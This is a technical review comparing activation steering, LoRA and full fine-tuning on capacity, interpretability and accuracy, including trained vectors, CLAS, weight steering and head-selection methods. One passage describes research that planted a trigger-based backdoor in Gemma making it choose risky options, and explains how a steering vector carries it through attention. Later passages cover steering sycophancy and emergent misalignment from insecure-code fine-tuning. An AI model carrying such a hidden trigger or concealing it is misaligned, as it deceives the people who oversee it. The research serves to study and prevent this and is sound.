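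| Behaviour | Trained shift | Best untrained vector |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in bullet points | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Answer in French | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Repeat the last word of the input | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Apply a letter cipher | 0.80 | 0.43 |

So training offered no gain for bullet points. It isn't clear why bullet points are so much easier to extract than French.

The trained shift also matched LoRA on 17 tests of knowledge, reasoning and text classification, which are more demanding than mentioning a concept or changing a format. Across the 18 models, accuracy averaged 0.620 before training, 0.745 with LoRA and 0.746 with the shift. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, LoRA used 9.2 million trained parameters and the shift used about 40,000.

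To see why so simple a form does so well, Gröger and colleagues took trained LoRAs apart. If z is the input to a weight matrix and μ is its average over many texts, the LoRA update BA adds

BAz = BAμ + BA(z − μ)

The first part of LoRA's effect is the same for every input, and the second varies. Keeping only the constant part preserved 85% of LoRA's improvement on the 17 tests. They conclude that adaptation consists mainly of a constant shift that brings out abilities the model already has. But removing the constant part still left 61% of the improvement, and up to 84% when they removed it in other ways. Since either part alone can produce most of the improvement on these tests, the better evidence for their view is that a shift trained by itself performs about as well as LoRA. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) also derives a first-order equivalence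 between changing weights and shifting activations.

Training the vector didn't close the gap everywhere. In a checkpoint of OLMo-2-7B saved after 9 billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA could make the model answer in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, but the trained vector worked for only 7 or 8. In a checkpoint saved after 105 billion tokens, the vector worked for 38 to 41. The gap also remained on a task that required counting the vowels in a list of made-up words and giving the remainder after dividing by 3. A rank-64 LoRA was right 55% of the time on one model and 52% on another, while the vector stayed close to the 33% expected by chance. In both cases the model apparently lacked something that adding a constant vector couldn't supply, so the form of the intervention matters there.

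### When training made things worse

The result for AxBench's plain trained vector is hard to reconcile with the idea that steering underperforms because it lacks gradients through the later layers. That vector was trained with those gradients, yet it came last, averaging only 0.026. A vector trained on the same kind of loss scored 0.650 in the RePS study.

The problem was probably the vector's strength. Wu and colleagues trained the vector at a strength of 1, with no limit on its length. To steer with it, they multiplied it by an adjustable factor and by the largest activation recorded along it. That activation also grows with the vector's length, so doubling the length quadruples the size of the intervention. The size in the test could therefore be very different from the size in training. ReFT-r1 avoided this because its vector had a fixed length, and its strength came from the activations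 along that vector in much the same way in training and in the test.

The RePS study avoided the mismatch differently, by drawing a random strength from a fixed set at each training step, so the vector had to work across a range of strengths. Wu and colleagues report that this made training much more stable. The failed AxBench vector was still good at detecting concepts (AUROC 0.912), which suggests that the problem was its strength rather than its direction.

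BiPO's low score is harder to explain, because its vectors had gradients, tuning and random strengths but still averaged 0.192, slightly below difference-in-means. Wu and colleagues suspect that BiPO's loss keeps the model too close to its original behaviour. A programming answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge is very unlikely under the unaltered model, so a method whose loss is measured relative to that model will struggle to produce one. Training by gradient descent helps only if the loss rewards the right behaviour.

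The loss also doesn't have to come from the final output. Heyman and Vandeputte imitated prompting best when they used gradient descent to match the prompted model's internal activations. End-to-end optimisation is one good way to find a vector, and the broader problem with difference-in-means seems to be that it doesn't optimise the steered model towards any target.

### What a trained direction means

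Some people still use averages even though training works much better. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) gives three reasons: trained methods are more complicated, have more settings to tune, and are harder to interpret. It recommends working out when a simple untrained vector is good enough.

Tuning the trained interventions took 168 runs for each combination on Gemma 3, though untrained vectors also need a search for the right strength.

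The bigger dispute is over whether interventions trained on the output are still interpretable. A researcher who computes a difference in means knows where it came from, and can use the same direction to detect the concept. Gröger and colleagues' trained shifts were poor detectors, with an average AUROC of 0.571, where 0.5 is chance. LoRA reached 0.686. But ReFT-r1 and AxBench's failed trained vector both scored above 0.9, so training on the output doesn't always make a direction a poor detector.

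A trained direction also isn't unique. Gröger and colleagues trained shifts for the same behaviour several times, changing only the random seed. The resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.91 on one model, so they pointed in nearly the same direction, but 0.13 on another, which is close to a right angle. Both vectors in a pair worked, and so did the vectors on the line between them. It is hard to call either one the model's direction for a behaviour when a nearly unrelated vector also works. The approximation o(0) + Jv shows how this can happen, since adding to v any u for which Ju is close to zero leaves the output, and therefore the loss, almost unchanged.

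Hewitt trained a single direction that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on which of four strengths is used. Much interpretability work assumes the linear representation hypothesis, under which a direction represents a concept and the distance along it represents the concept's intensity, so changing the strength shouldn't change the task. In another experiment, two vectors each steered towards their own task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated third.

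Hewitt's experiments show that these vectors exist, but not that ordinary training tends to find them, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may really be linear. One could object that the vectors are artificial because Hewitt optimised them to behave this way, and that a difference in means is more natural. Hewitt disagrees, arguing that averages in a space with thousands of dimensions are odd objects too, and fairly asks anyone who relies on the distinction to define it. However one finds a vector, one should test what it does at the strength one plans to use.

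### Learning only the strength

A compromise is to take a direction from interpretability and train only how hard to push along it. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, call their version CLAS. At each layer it changes the activation to

h' = h + (c · h + b)d

The direction d comes from a probe and stays fixed, while gradient descent fits c and b to make the desired responses more likely. The strength c · h + b depends on h, so it can differ at every token. The trained sensing vector that improved GPT-6 Astra's edit to Qwen uses the same idea.

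Because its strength varies, CLAS can steer parts of the same output differently, which a constant push can't do. In one demonstration, a model had to fill two fields of a structured answer with rewrites of a text and copy the original into a third. CLAS made one rewrite more positive and the other more negative, and the model still copied the original correctly.

Hsu and colleagues tested it with four models of 1 to 70 billion parameters on 11 tasks, such as using C++ to solve programming problems without being asked to. It had higher average accuracy than fixed-strength steering on every model, whether the direction came from difference-in-means or from either of two kinds of probe. They report that it also matched or exceeded LoRA and ReFT.

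DSAS, another adaptive method in the same comparison, sets its strength with a second probe instead of training it on the output, and it did no better than fixed-strength steering. DSAS is also less flexible, because all its layers share one overall strength, but the result suggests that varying the strength isn't enough without a good way to choose it.

CLAS beat LoRA in a narrow setting. Every method had only ten example responses per task, and LoRA had rank 1 and changed one matrix in each layer. CLAS also used 50 to 200 labelled prompts to find its direction, and LoRA couldn't use these. Hsu and colleagues point out that labels are much cheaper than written responses, so a developer with many labels and few responses might well prefer CLAS. The comparison is less informative for a developer with a thousand good responses.

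The case for interpretability is that d still represents the concept. Hsu and colleagues found that the directions learned by LoRA and ReFT detected concepts only slightly better than random directions, while the probe directions in CLAS detected them accurately. A researcher can therefore use the same probe direction to monitor a concept and to steer it.

But CLAS trains more than a single strength value. In a model whose activations have 4,096 numbers, c and b together have 4,097 at each layer, one more than a steering vector. *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (2024) comes closer to training strength alone, since its basic version learns only how much to strengthen, weaken or reverse activation vectors the model already produces. It performed about as well as steering vectors, though only on synthetic tasks.

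With that many trained numbers, the direction may not need to mean much. On several tasks, CLAS could steer a model using a random direction at each layer, or a single neuron, though these generally did worse than directions from probes. So success with a probe's direction doesn't by itself show that the model responded to the concept the probe detects.

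## What can LoRA express that a steering vector or a single-location edit cannot?

A steering vector shifts every activation by the same amount, whereas LoRA can shift each one differently. LoRA also usually has far more trainable parameters. This extra capacity matters little when the goal is to make a model mention a topic or adopt a general tendency, and some LoRAs end up adding nearly the same vector whatever the input. The capacity matters more when the right change depends on the details of the input, or when a model has to learn a lot of new information.

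### Steering and fine-tuning as changes to one layer

Most of a transformer's weights belong to linear layers. A linear layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, and may also add a fixed vector b, known as the bias. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, describe steering and fine-tuning as changes to the same formula:

output = (W + ΔW)h + (b + Δb)

Adding a steering vector v to the layer's output changes only the bias (Δb = v), whereas LoRA changes only the weight matrix (ΔW = BA, leaving out the scaling constant).

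Rescaling or removing a direction, as ThinkEdit does, also changes the matrix. Multiplying the part of the output along a length-1 vector u by 1 + c gives

(I + c uuᵀ)W = W + (cu)(uᵀW)

Here cu is a single column and uᵀW is a single row, so their product has rank 1. A rank-1 LoRA with B = cu and A = uᵀW makes exactly this edit. LoRA can also use an A that does not depend on u.

A rank-8 LoRA can't exactly reproduce the effect of scaling a whole attention head, even though the person scaling the head chooses only one number. Doubling a head's output adds a second copy of its output matrix, and the rank of that change is usually the width of the head, often 128.

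To see what a matrix can do that a vector can't, suppose a task requires the second number in an activation to copy the first, so that (1, 0) becomes (1, 1) and (−1, 0) becomes (−1, −1). No steering vector can do this, because it would have to raise the second number in one case and lower it in the other. A rank-1 update can, with

B = (0, 1)ᵀ and A = (1, 0)

This adds (0, 1) to the first activation and (0, −1) to the second.

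However, BA can't add the same vector to every possible input, since it adds nothing to an input of zero. It comes close when the inputs share a large average component. This is how a constant shift could account for so much of the effect of the LoRAs that Gröger and colleagues analyzed.

These limits apply only at the layer where the intervention is made. Later layers are non-linear, so a constant shift can still affect different inputs differently.

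### Counting the numbers

The table counts trainable numbers for a model with 32 layers and activations 4,096 numbers long.

| Change | Trainable numbers |
|---|---|
| One steering vector | 4,096 |
| A steering vector at each layer | 131,072 |
| Rank-8 LoRA on one square matrix | 65,536 |
| Rank-8 LoRA on four square matrices in each layer | 8,388,608 |
| All of one square matrix | 16,777,216 |

The LoRA on four matrices per layer has 2,048 times as many parameters as one steering vector. But an edit at a single location can train even more parameters than that LoRA if it updates a whole matrix. In Llama-3-8B, LocFT-BF trains one MLP matrix with about 59 million weights, which may help explain how it could learn so many facts by editing one place.

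Training more parameters doesn't necessarily give better control. Xu and colleagues trained a vector, a LoRA and a whole matrix at one layer of two models, with the same losses. The table gives the three methods' overall scores, out of 2, on ten AxBench concepts.

| Form | Gemma-2-9B, language modelling | Gemma-2-9B, RePS | Qwen-2.5-7B, language modelling | Qwen-2.5-7B, RePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
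| Vector | 1.45 | 1.56 | 1.58 | 1.64 |
| LoRA | 1.52 | 1.65 | 1.32 | 1.40 |
| Whole matrix | 1.45 | 1.64 | 1.13 | 1.42 |

LoRA was slightly ahead of the vector on Gemma and clearly behind it on Qwen, and training the whole matrix never gave the best score. Difference-in-means scored 1.06 on Gemma and 1.00 on Qwen. Ten concepts is a small sample, and they were probably easy, since the unaltered models already scored almost 0.5. Still, limited capacity doesn't seem to have held the vector back.

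### What steering misses inside a transformer block

Adila and colleagues worked out more precisely which weight changes steering can imitate. They studied the kind of MLP that most current models use, which has three matrices:

m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)

MLP(h) = W_d m

Here φ is non-linear, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and m is the vector of neuron activations. Each column of W_d is the vector that one neuron writes to the residual stream.

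Suppose someone steers before the MLP by adding a small Δh to its input. Ignoring terms that involve products of small changes, the output changes by

W_d[(φ′(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h) ⊙ (W_g Δh) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u Δh)]

Fine-tuning changes the three matrices instead, and the output changes by

(ΔW_d)m + W_d[(φ′(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h) ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (ΔW_u h)]

The bracketed terms have the same structure, and they match if W_g Δh equals ΔW_g h and W_u Δh equals ΔW_u h. However, steering before the MLP has no term corresponding to (ΔW_d)m, so it can change how strongly each neuron fires but not the vector each neuron writes. Fine-tuning, ROME, and GPT-6 Astra's edit to Qwen can all change that vector.

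Steering might make up for this by getting other neurons to fire, but Adila and Cooper point out in *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning* that this would have to work for every token, which is very restrictive.

Steering after the MLP avoids this problem. If the intervention multiplies the MLP's output by a low-rank matrix M and adds the result, the new output is

W_d m + M W_d m = (W_d + M W_d)m

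so it has the same effect as changing W_d by M W_d. However, the MLP's output is only part of what leaves the block. The rest is the residual stream x, which bypasses the MLP on what researchers call a skip connection. In a Llama model that Adila and colleagues measured, the MLP's output was only 40–70% as large as the output of the whole block, depending on the layer.

They therefore steer after the whole block, once the model has added the two parts together. The table compares what this steering adds with what LoRA on W_d adds.

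| Method | Added to the block's output |
|---|---|
| LoRA on W_d | BAm |
| Steering after the block | Mx + M W_d m |

Steering can transform x, which earlier layers wrote, through the term Mx. LoRA on this matrix can't do that, but it can change the MLP's contribution without changing x, whereas steering has to apply the same M to both.

This is only loosely "steering". M is a trained low-rank matrix and the change depends on the input, so the method resembles LoRA more than adding a vector.

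### How close steering came to full fine-tuning

Adila and colleagues trained this intervention at every layer and compared it with full fine-tuning, LoRA and ReFT on six tests of common sense, mathematics and long inputs. They report average accuracy within 0.2–0.9% of full fine-tuning while training at most 0.04% of the parameters, whereas LoRA trained roughly ten times as many. The table shows the average difference from full fine-tuning, in percentage points, for three of their four models.

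| Model | LoRA | ReFT | Steering after the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.2 | −6.5 | −0.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −1.7 | −10.9 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.8 | −4.7 | −0.9 |

On Qwen3-4B, LoRA did better than full fine-tuning and steering did worse, so the method does not consistently outperform LoRA, as the abstract claims it does. On Gemma, LoRA's whole deficit relative to full fine-tuning came from ListOps, a test of nested operations on lists of numbers, where LoRA scored 53.6% and full fine-tuning scored 65.8%. On the other five tests, LoRA did slightly better than full fine-tuning on average.

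Steering also beat LoRA, 84.7% to 81.5%, when a small model was trained with reinforcement learning on grade-school maths. On a test of following instructions it scored 11.3% to LoRA's 10.5%, but each figure had a standard error of about half a point. Overall, the method roughly matches LoRA with a tenth of the parameters. The experiments don't show how much of the benefit comes from the location and how much from steering at every layer, and the algebra holds only for small changes.

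Their simplest version trained one fixed vector per layer and averaged 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning, depending on the model. The biggest gap was on ListOps with Qwen3-4B, where the vectors scored 65.3%, low-rank steering 74.0% and LoRA 78.0%. The right answer to a ListOps problem depends on every operation in it, so one would expect a constant shift to do poorly. But with Llama-3.2-1B, the vectors scored 64.6% on ListOps and LoRA scored 60.0%, so which form is good enough depends on more than the task.

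*Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering* found that, in a toy classification problem, making the shift depend on the activation helped with complicated changes but required more data than a fixed vector for easy ones. The study did not involve LoRA.

### LoRAs that act like a single vector

Fine-tuned models sometimes learn more than their training examples state. For example, a model trained on the distances from "City 12345" to other cities may be able to identify City 12345. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that LoRA often achieves this by doing little more than adding one vector.

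They trained rank-64 LoRAs on the MLPs of Gemma 3 12B for tasks that included identifying hidden cities, describing hidden mathematical functions, and recognising that the model itself had become inclined to take risks. For LoRAs trained at a single layer, they recorded the vectors added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The cosine similarity between any two of the vectors was almost always close to 1 or −1, so the LoRA was adding multiples of roughly one vector, though it could have used 64 dimensions.

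Wang and colleagues next trained steering vectors from scratch for the same tasks. These matched or beat LoRA at applying what the model had learned to new kinds of question. LoRA on every layer did worst on the cities and functions tasks and almost always failed the new questions, probably because its extra capacity led it to overfit.

For the cities and functions, however, the researchers helped the vectors by adding them only at the tokens of the code name. This set in advance when the intervention would act, which LoRA had to learn. Vectors extracted from the trained LoRAs also worked less reliably than the LoRAs themselves.

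The narrow training data may also make LoRA look more like a vector than it usually is. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models' activations on the first five tokens of unrelated web text before and after fine-tuning on a single theme. Steering with the average difference made the models write text like their training data. One model trained on false facts about baking brought up cake when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

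Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed this constant difference. The paper suggests that the difference is a form of overfitting to examples that all have something in common, and warns that models fine-tuned on such examples may be a poor guide to broader fine-tuning. The paper does not compare steering with LoRA.

### One vector, several effects

Wang and colleagues also trained Gemma to choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. With the same trained vector added at the last token before the answer for every input, Gemma followed the rule almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind, even though the rule seems to require a change that depends on the input.

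They suggest that the vector changes what the last token attends to. If the trigger's token carries information that favours risk, a fixed change to the last token's query can make attention pick up that information, which is absent without the trigger. The backdoor stopped working when they restored the last token's original queries in every layer, which supports this explanation, though they describe the evidence as preliminary. Neither the vector nor LoRA enabled the model to report that it had a backdoor.

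So one vector can have different effects on different inputs. Hewitt's four-task direction, from November 2026, also had different effects at different strengths.

If the later layers were linear, doubling a steering vector would double its effect on next-token scores, and making it stronger could not introduce a new task. Xu and colleagues found roughly linear behaviour only at low strengths. As they strengthened vectors, LoRAs and whole-matrix interventions, the model's preference for the target concept rose almost linearly and then levelled off, while its ability to write a sensible answer declined.

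Hewitt tested two assumptions that Chris Olah of Anthropic set out in 2024. The first is that scaling a direction changes the intensity of its concept, which the four-task direction contradicts. The second is that adding two directions combines their concepts, which is contradicted by the two vectors whose sum steered towards an unrelated task.

Earlier counterexamples were milder. For example, researchers had found that models arrange the days of the week in a ring, but linear methods can still read the day from it. Hewitt's vectors are strong evidence that not every direction in a common language model corresponds to one concept.

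The four-task vector also shows that a few thousand numbers can encode more than one behaviour, but someone has to select the task by setting the vector's strength. A rank-1 LoRA adds b(a · h), where b is a direction and a · h is a strength that depends on the input. In principle, it could use one direction and select among the four tasks without anyone setting the strength.

### Subtracting one fine-tune from another

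Changes to weights can also be steered with, in much the same way as activations. *Contrastive weight steering* does this by fine-tuning a model twice, once towards a behaviour and once towards its opposite. If θ₊ and θ₋ are the resulting weights, the steered model has weights

θ′ = θ + k(θ₊ − θ₋)

where θ is the original model and k sets the strength. The subtraction cancels changes that the two fine-tunes share, such as learning the format of the examples. If both are rank-r LoRAs, the difference between them has a rank of at most 2r in each matrix.

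*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* tested this on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and on misaligned behaviour. Weight steering often generalised further than activation steering, controlling the behaviour on less familiar inputs before it damaged the model's general abilities. It could also undo some of the sycophancy a model picked up when fine-tuned for another task, without losing the improvement on that task.

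This may be because the effect of a weight change can depend on the input. But the two methods also differ in how they choose their values, since gradient descent produced the weight direction and averaging produced the activation vectors. A comparison with trained activation vectors would show how much of the advantage comes from changing the weights.

### Where LoRA needs to go

LoRA's capacity depends on which matrices it changes. Hu and colleagues originally recommended applying it only to attention, and many later studies did so. Schulman found that this works poorly. On Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-256 LoRA on attention did worse than a rank-128 LoRA on the MLPs, though both had about a quarter of a billion parameters. Adding attention to the MLPs did not improve results further.

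Schulman's proposed explanation is that the layers with the most parameters have the most influence on how a small training step changes the model's predictions. In most transformers, these are the MLPs, so a LoRA that leaves them out learns differently from full fine-tuning from the start, even with little data.

Several LoRA baselines in the steering literature, including those in SteerScope and in the test that SKOP won, left out the MLPs. Their scores may reflect that choice more than what LoRA can do.

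*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured capacity directly by training LoRAs to memorise random text. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Random tokens have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only if it has stored them. The table gives results for a small model with 2.2 million parameters.

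| What they trained | Trainable numbers | Bits stored per number |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA on attention and MLPs, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on MLPs, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on attention, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| 190 prompt vectors | 36,000 | 0.19 |

The MLPs' advantage was much bigger on Qwen2.5-0.5B, where LoRA stored 2.27 bits per number in the MLPs and 0.53 in attention. Tan and colleagues note that an MLP update changes the activation at a token directly, whereas an attention update acts only through averages over earlier tokens.

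Prompt vectors, which are trained vectors placed in front of the text as if they were extra tokens, stored only a sixteenth as much as a LoRA with the same number of parameters. This was a single run, and prompt vectors aren't steering vectors, but the result shows that two interventions with the same number of parameters can have very different capacities.

### When capacity runs out

At 2 to 3.4 bits per parameter, the LoRA with 8.4 million parameters could store about 17 to 29 million bits. At the same rate, a steering vector with 4,096 parameters could store at most about 14,000 bits, and probably far fewer.

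Schulman estimates that memorising ordinary text takes about 1 bit per token. AxBench had 72 positive examples per concept. If each was 100 tokens long, memorising all of them would take about 7,200 bits, and learning to mention the concept should take far less. Lack of capacity is therefore unlikely to explain why difference-in-means did so badly on AxBench.

Reinforcement learning also needs little capacity, because the model learns from one score per answer rather than from every token of a reference answer. A score of right or wrong provides at most 1 bit of information. In one of Schulman's experiments, 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provided at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters. LoRA matched full fine-tuning in these experiments even at rank 1.

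*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) took this to an extreme with a version of LoRA that fixes almost everything in advance and trains a handful of numbers that adjust matrices throughout the model. The table shows accuracy on grade-school maths problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 76% before this training.

| Trained numbers | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
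|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The 13 numbers take up only 26 bytes. That can hardly hold the skill of arithmetic, so training them must mostly bring out what Qwen could already do. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. They suggest that supervised fine-tuning needs larger updates than reinforcement learning because it also trains the model to copy irrelevant details of each solution. Tan and colleagues found a similar difference when they trained the same LoRA with each method to add three-digit numbers. At equal accuracy, the LoRA trained with supervised fine-tuning had stored about three times as much information specific to the training examples.

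Steering vectors do well under the same conditions. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trained a vector at each layer with reinforcement learning and matched full fine-tuning on standard maths tests, but cautions that other tasks might need more capacity. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) also matched full fine-tuning with vectors at every layer. With random sampling, no single-layer vector matched the full set, but several did when the models always chose the most likely next token. Both papers emphasise comparisons with full fine-tuning, not LoRA.

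Capacity becomes a constraint when a model has to learn a large amount of new material. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2025) trained models on programming and mathematics, using either about 100,000 questions with answers or about 20 billion tokens of text. LoRA at the usual low ranks did substantially worse than full fine-tuning, though it preserved the models' other abilities better. By Schulman's estimate, 20 billion tokens contain about 20 billion bits, roughly a thousand times what the LoRA with 8.4 million numbers could hold. A model needs to learn less than that, since it doesn't have to memorise the text, but a steering vector could not store even a small part of it.

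A steering vector can also fail to fit a small dataset if the task requires a computation that the model can't already do, as in Gröger and colleagues' vowel-counting task. Adding the same vector every time was not enough because the model needed to treat each list of words differently. The rule fits in a sentence, so the number of bits wasn't the obstacle.

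## Can interpretability make fine-tuning itself work better?

Interpretability can guide fine-tuning instead of competing with it. It can help developers choose which parts of a model to train, or keep the model from learning unwanted traits. In two studies, models scored about four percentage points higher when well-chosen parts were trained than when random parts were, but the gains over ordinary LoRA were smaller or less consistent. Methods for blocking unwanted traits have suppressed them in controlled experiments but have been less reliable on a real training dataset.

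### Selecting attention heads with LoFiT

Li and colleagues' truthfulness method picked attention heads with linear probes and added a difference-in-means vector to each. Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LoFiT*, kept the two steps but used gradient descent for both. LoFiT first multiplies the output z of every head by trained factors:

z' = (1 + A) ⊙ z

A starts near zero, and a penalty on its size keeps most of its entries small. LoFiT selects the heads with the largest A, usually 3–10% of them, and then discards A. It trains a new vector v for each selected head and adds it to the head's output:

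z' = z + v

LoFiT produces a set of small steering vectors, trained end to end. It counts as localisation only in the sense that it identifies which attention heads matter for a task, since it doesn't use causal patching.

Yin and colleagues used at most 500 training examples for each of three tasks: TruthfulQA, MQuAKE (with the edited fact stated in the prompt) and CLUTRR, a set of puzzles about family relationships. They also trained vectors at heads chosen in other ways, which shows how much the choice of heads mattered. The table averages accuracy over the three tasks and three models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, with 3% of heads selected.

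| Heads | Vectors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Picked by probes | Difference-in-means | 47.6% |
| Random | Trained | 69.4% |
| Picked by probes | Trained | 71.9% |
| Picked by LoFiT | Trained | 73.4% |

Training the vectors at the probed heads, instead of computing them as averages, raised accuracy by 24 points. Using LoFiT's heads instead of random ones for the trained vectors added only 4 points. Similarly, Wang and Veitch had found that trained edits at random heads in Alpaca often worked nearly as well as edits at probed ones.

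The benefit of good heads also varied by task, from 6.4 points on TruthfulQA to 4.9 on MQuAKE and 0.5 on CLUTRR. On TruthfulQA, using heads selected for a different task lowered performance by up to 10 points and could be worse than using random heads.

LoFiT performed about as well as LoRA. With 10% of heads, it averaged 75.2% on the same three datasets, compared with 74.9% for LoRA. On four tests of common sense, question answering and mathematics, it was 1.3 points behind on both Llama models. But on Llama 2-7B it needed only 12,000 trained parameters in the final model, while LoRA needed 4.2 million. It also did better than LoRA with 100 examples or fewer, and training it on TruthfulQA did less harm to the model's answers on other question sets.

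### Learning the heads and the changes together

Lai, Fraser and Titov (2025), in *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, merged LoFiT's two steps into one training run. Their method, JoLA, changes each head's output to

z' = (1 + g_m m) ⊙ z + g_a a

Here m rescales the output, a shifts it, and g_m and g_a are gates with values from 0 to 1. If both gates are 0, the head is unchanged. The loss includes a penalty on the expected number of open gates, so training gradually closes the gates that don't help enough to justify the penalty.

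The table shows accuracy with 200 training examples per task. "Reasoning" is an average over eight commonsense tests, and "knowledge" covers 14 academic subjects.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | Llama-3.1-8B, knowledge | Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | Qwen2.5-7B, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 53.7% | 40.0% | 78.7% | 37.2% |
| LoRA | 66.6% | 42.1% | 78.3% | 46.2% |
| LoFiT | 56.2% | 27.8% | 69.9% | 43.1% |
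| JoLA | 70.6% | 47.0% | 82.4% | 51.6% |

JoLA beat LoRA by 4 to 5 points in every column. It also won on six selected tasks with Llama models of 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters.

LoFiT, however, did not come close to LoRA in this independent test, and in two columns it did worse than no training. This may be partly because Lai and colleagues averaged each method's results over five choices of hyperparameters, which penalises any method that needs careful tuning. JoLA's lead could therefore mean that it is less sensitive to hyperparameters, not that its best results are better. That difference might not matter to a developer with 200 examples and little time.

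It is also unclear how much of JoLA's performance comes from finding the right heads. Results got worse when the gates were removed and the method edited every head, and three other ways of learning which heads to select also did worse. But the main experiments don't include a comparison with randomly chosen heads, so the gates may help mostly by limiting the number of edits. Adila and colleagues make the related complaint that learning the location along with the edit offers little insight into why some locations work better.

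### Giving LoRA more capacity in some layers

A more direct use of circuit analysis is to decide where LoRA should have a higher rank. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on arithmetic and looked for the circuit before and after. They scored each connection between components with a gradient-based approximation to causal patching. Fine-tuning changed the connections in a circuit much more than it changed which components belonged to it.

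CircuitLoRA gives rank 32 to the five layers whose connections changed most and rank 8 to all the others. The control gives rank 32 to five randomly chosen layers instead. Each figure is an average over five runs.

| Method | Parameters trained | Addition and subtraction | Number sequences | Average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.88% | 78.4% | 83.4% | 89.2% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 1.75% | 80.5% | 92.7% | 92.2% |
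| Higher rank in random layers | 0.72% | 77.5% | 81.7% | 88.6% |
| CircuitLoRA | 0.72% | 82.7% | 92.2% | 92.6% |

CircuitLoRA beat the random-layer control by 4.0 points with the same number of parameters, which is good evidence that the circuit identified useful layers. It beat rank-16 LoRA by 3.4 points and rank-32 LoRA by only 0.4, though rank-32 LoRA had more than twice as many parameters as CircuitLoRA. When Wang and colleagues raised the ranks to 32 and 64, the advantage over random layers halved to 2.0 points, so choosing layers well seems to matter most when there are few trainable parameters.

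The drawback is that one has to fine-tune the model to find the circuit, and then fine-tune it again. Wang and colleagues partly avoid this for two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45 by combining the circuits for addition and multiplication to choose the layers. This gave 65.5% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for random layers and 67.2% for the circuit of the two-step task itself. All of these results come from one paper and cover only arithmetic. *IFCLoRA* (2026), which uses the idea of a circuit to set LoRA's ranks before training, notes that extracting full circuits often takes a lot of compute.

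Adaptive-LoRA, introduced in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (Zuo, Huang and Wang, 2026), avoids the first fine-tune. It sets the attention or MLP output of each layer in turn to zero in the original model and measures how much the probability of the model's top prediction changes. This calibration used 30 inputs and took about a minute or less. The method then trains a LoRA in only the 30% of layers with the largest effects.

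Compared with LoRA in every layer, this raised average accuracy on eight commonsense tests by 1.2 to 2.2 points on four models of up to 3 billion parameters. It made no difference on an 8-billion-parameter model and lowered the score by 0.2 points on one with 32 billion. These results come from single runs, and the average change over three runs was slightly positive even for the largest model. The gain on the smallest model means little, since both versions scored close to chance on most of the tests. The LoRAs were also applied only to attention matrices, which Schulman found to be a poor choice.

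Zuo and colleagues compared their selected layers with random ones only on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Training 12 selected layers out of 36 gave a perplexity 25% lower than training 12 random ones. I calculate from their figures that the selected layers' perplexity was about 12.3, whereas training all 36 layers gave 5.75.

So the selection beat chance in that test but was far worse than ordinary LoRA.

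Researchers can also train steering and LoRA together. Adila and colleagues found that this barely helped at first, because the two methods learned changes in the same directions. Forcing their changes to be at right angles gave gains of up to 3.8% over either method alone.

Knowing where a model stores information should also help with unlearning, since a developer wants to remove one thing and leave everything else. Boglioni and colleagues tested this with planted personal details. Knowing the right weights helped for some kinds of detail, but existing methods could barely find those weights, so developers can't yet get that benefit.

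### Blocking an unwanted lesson

Fine-tuning can teach a model behavior its developers didn't intend. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. Two methods from 2025 try to prevent such side effects without changing the training data.

Casademunt and colleagues' concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) starts with a direction u, of length 1, that represents the unwanted concept. During training, it removes that direction from the activations:

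h' = h − (u · h)u

Later layers then receive nothing along u. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to h', the gradient with respect to h is

g − (u · g)u

which has no component along u. Gradient descent therefore gets no signal to move the activation in that direction, and has to lower the loss some other way. After training, the model runs without the ablation.

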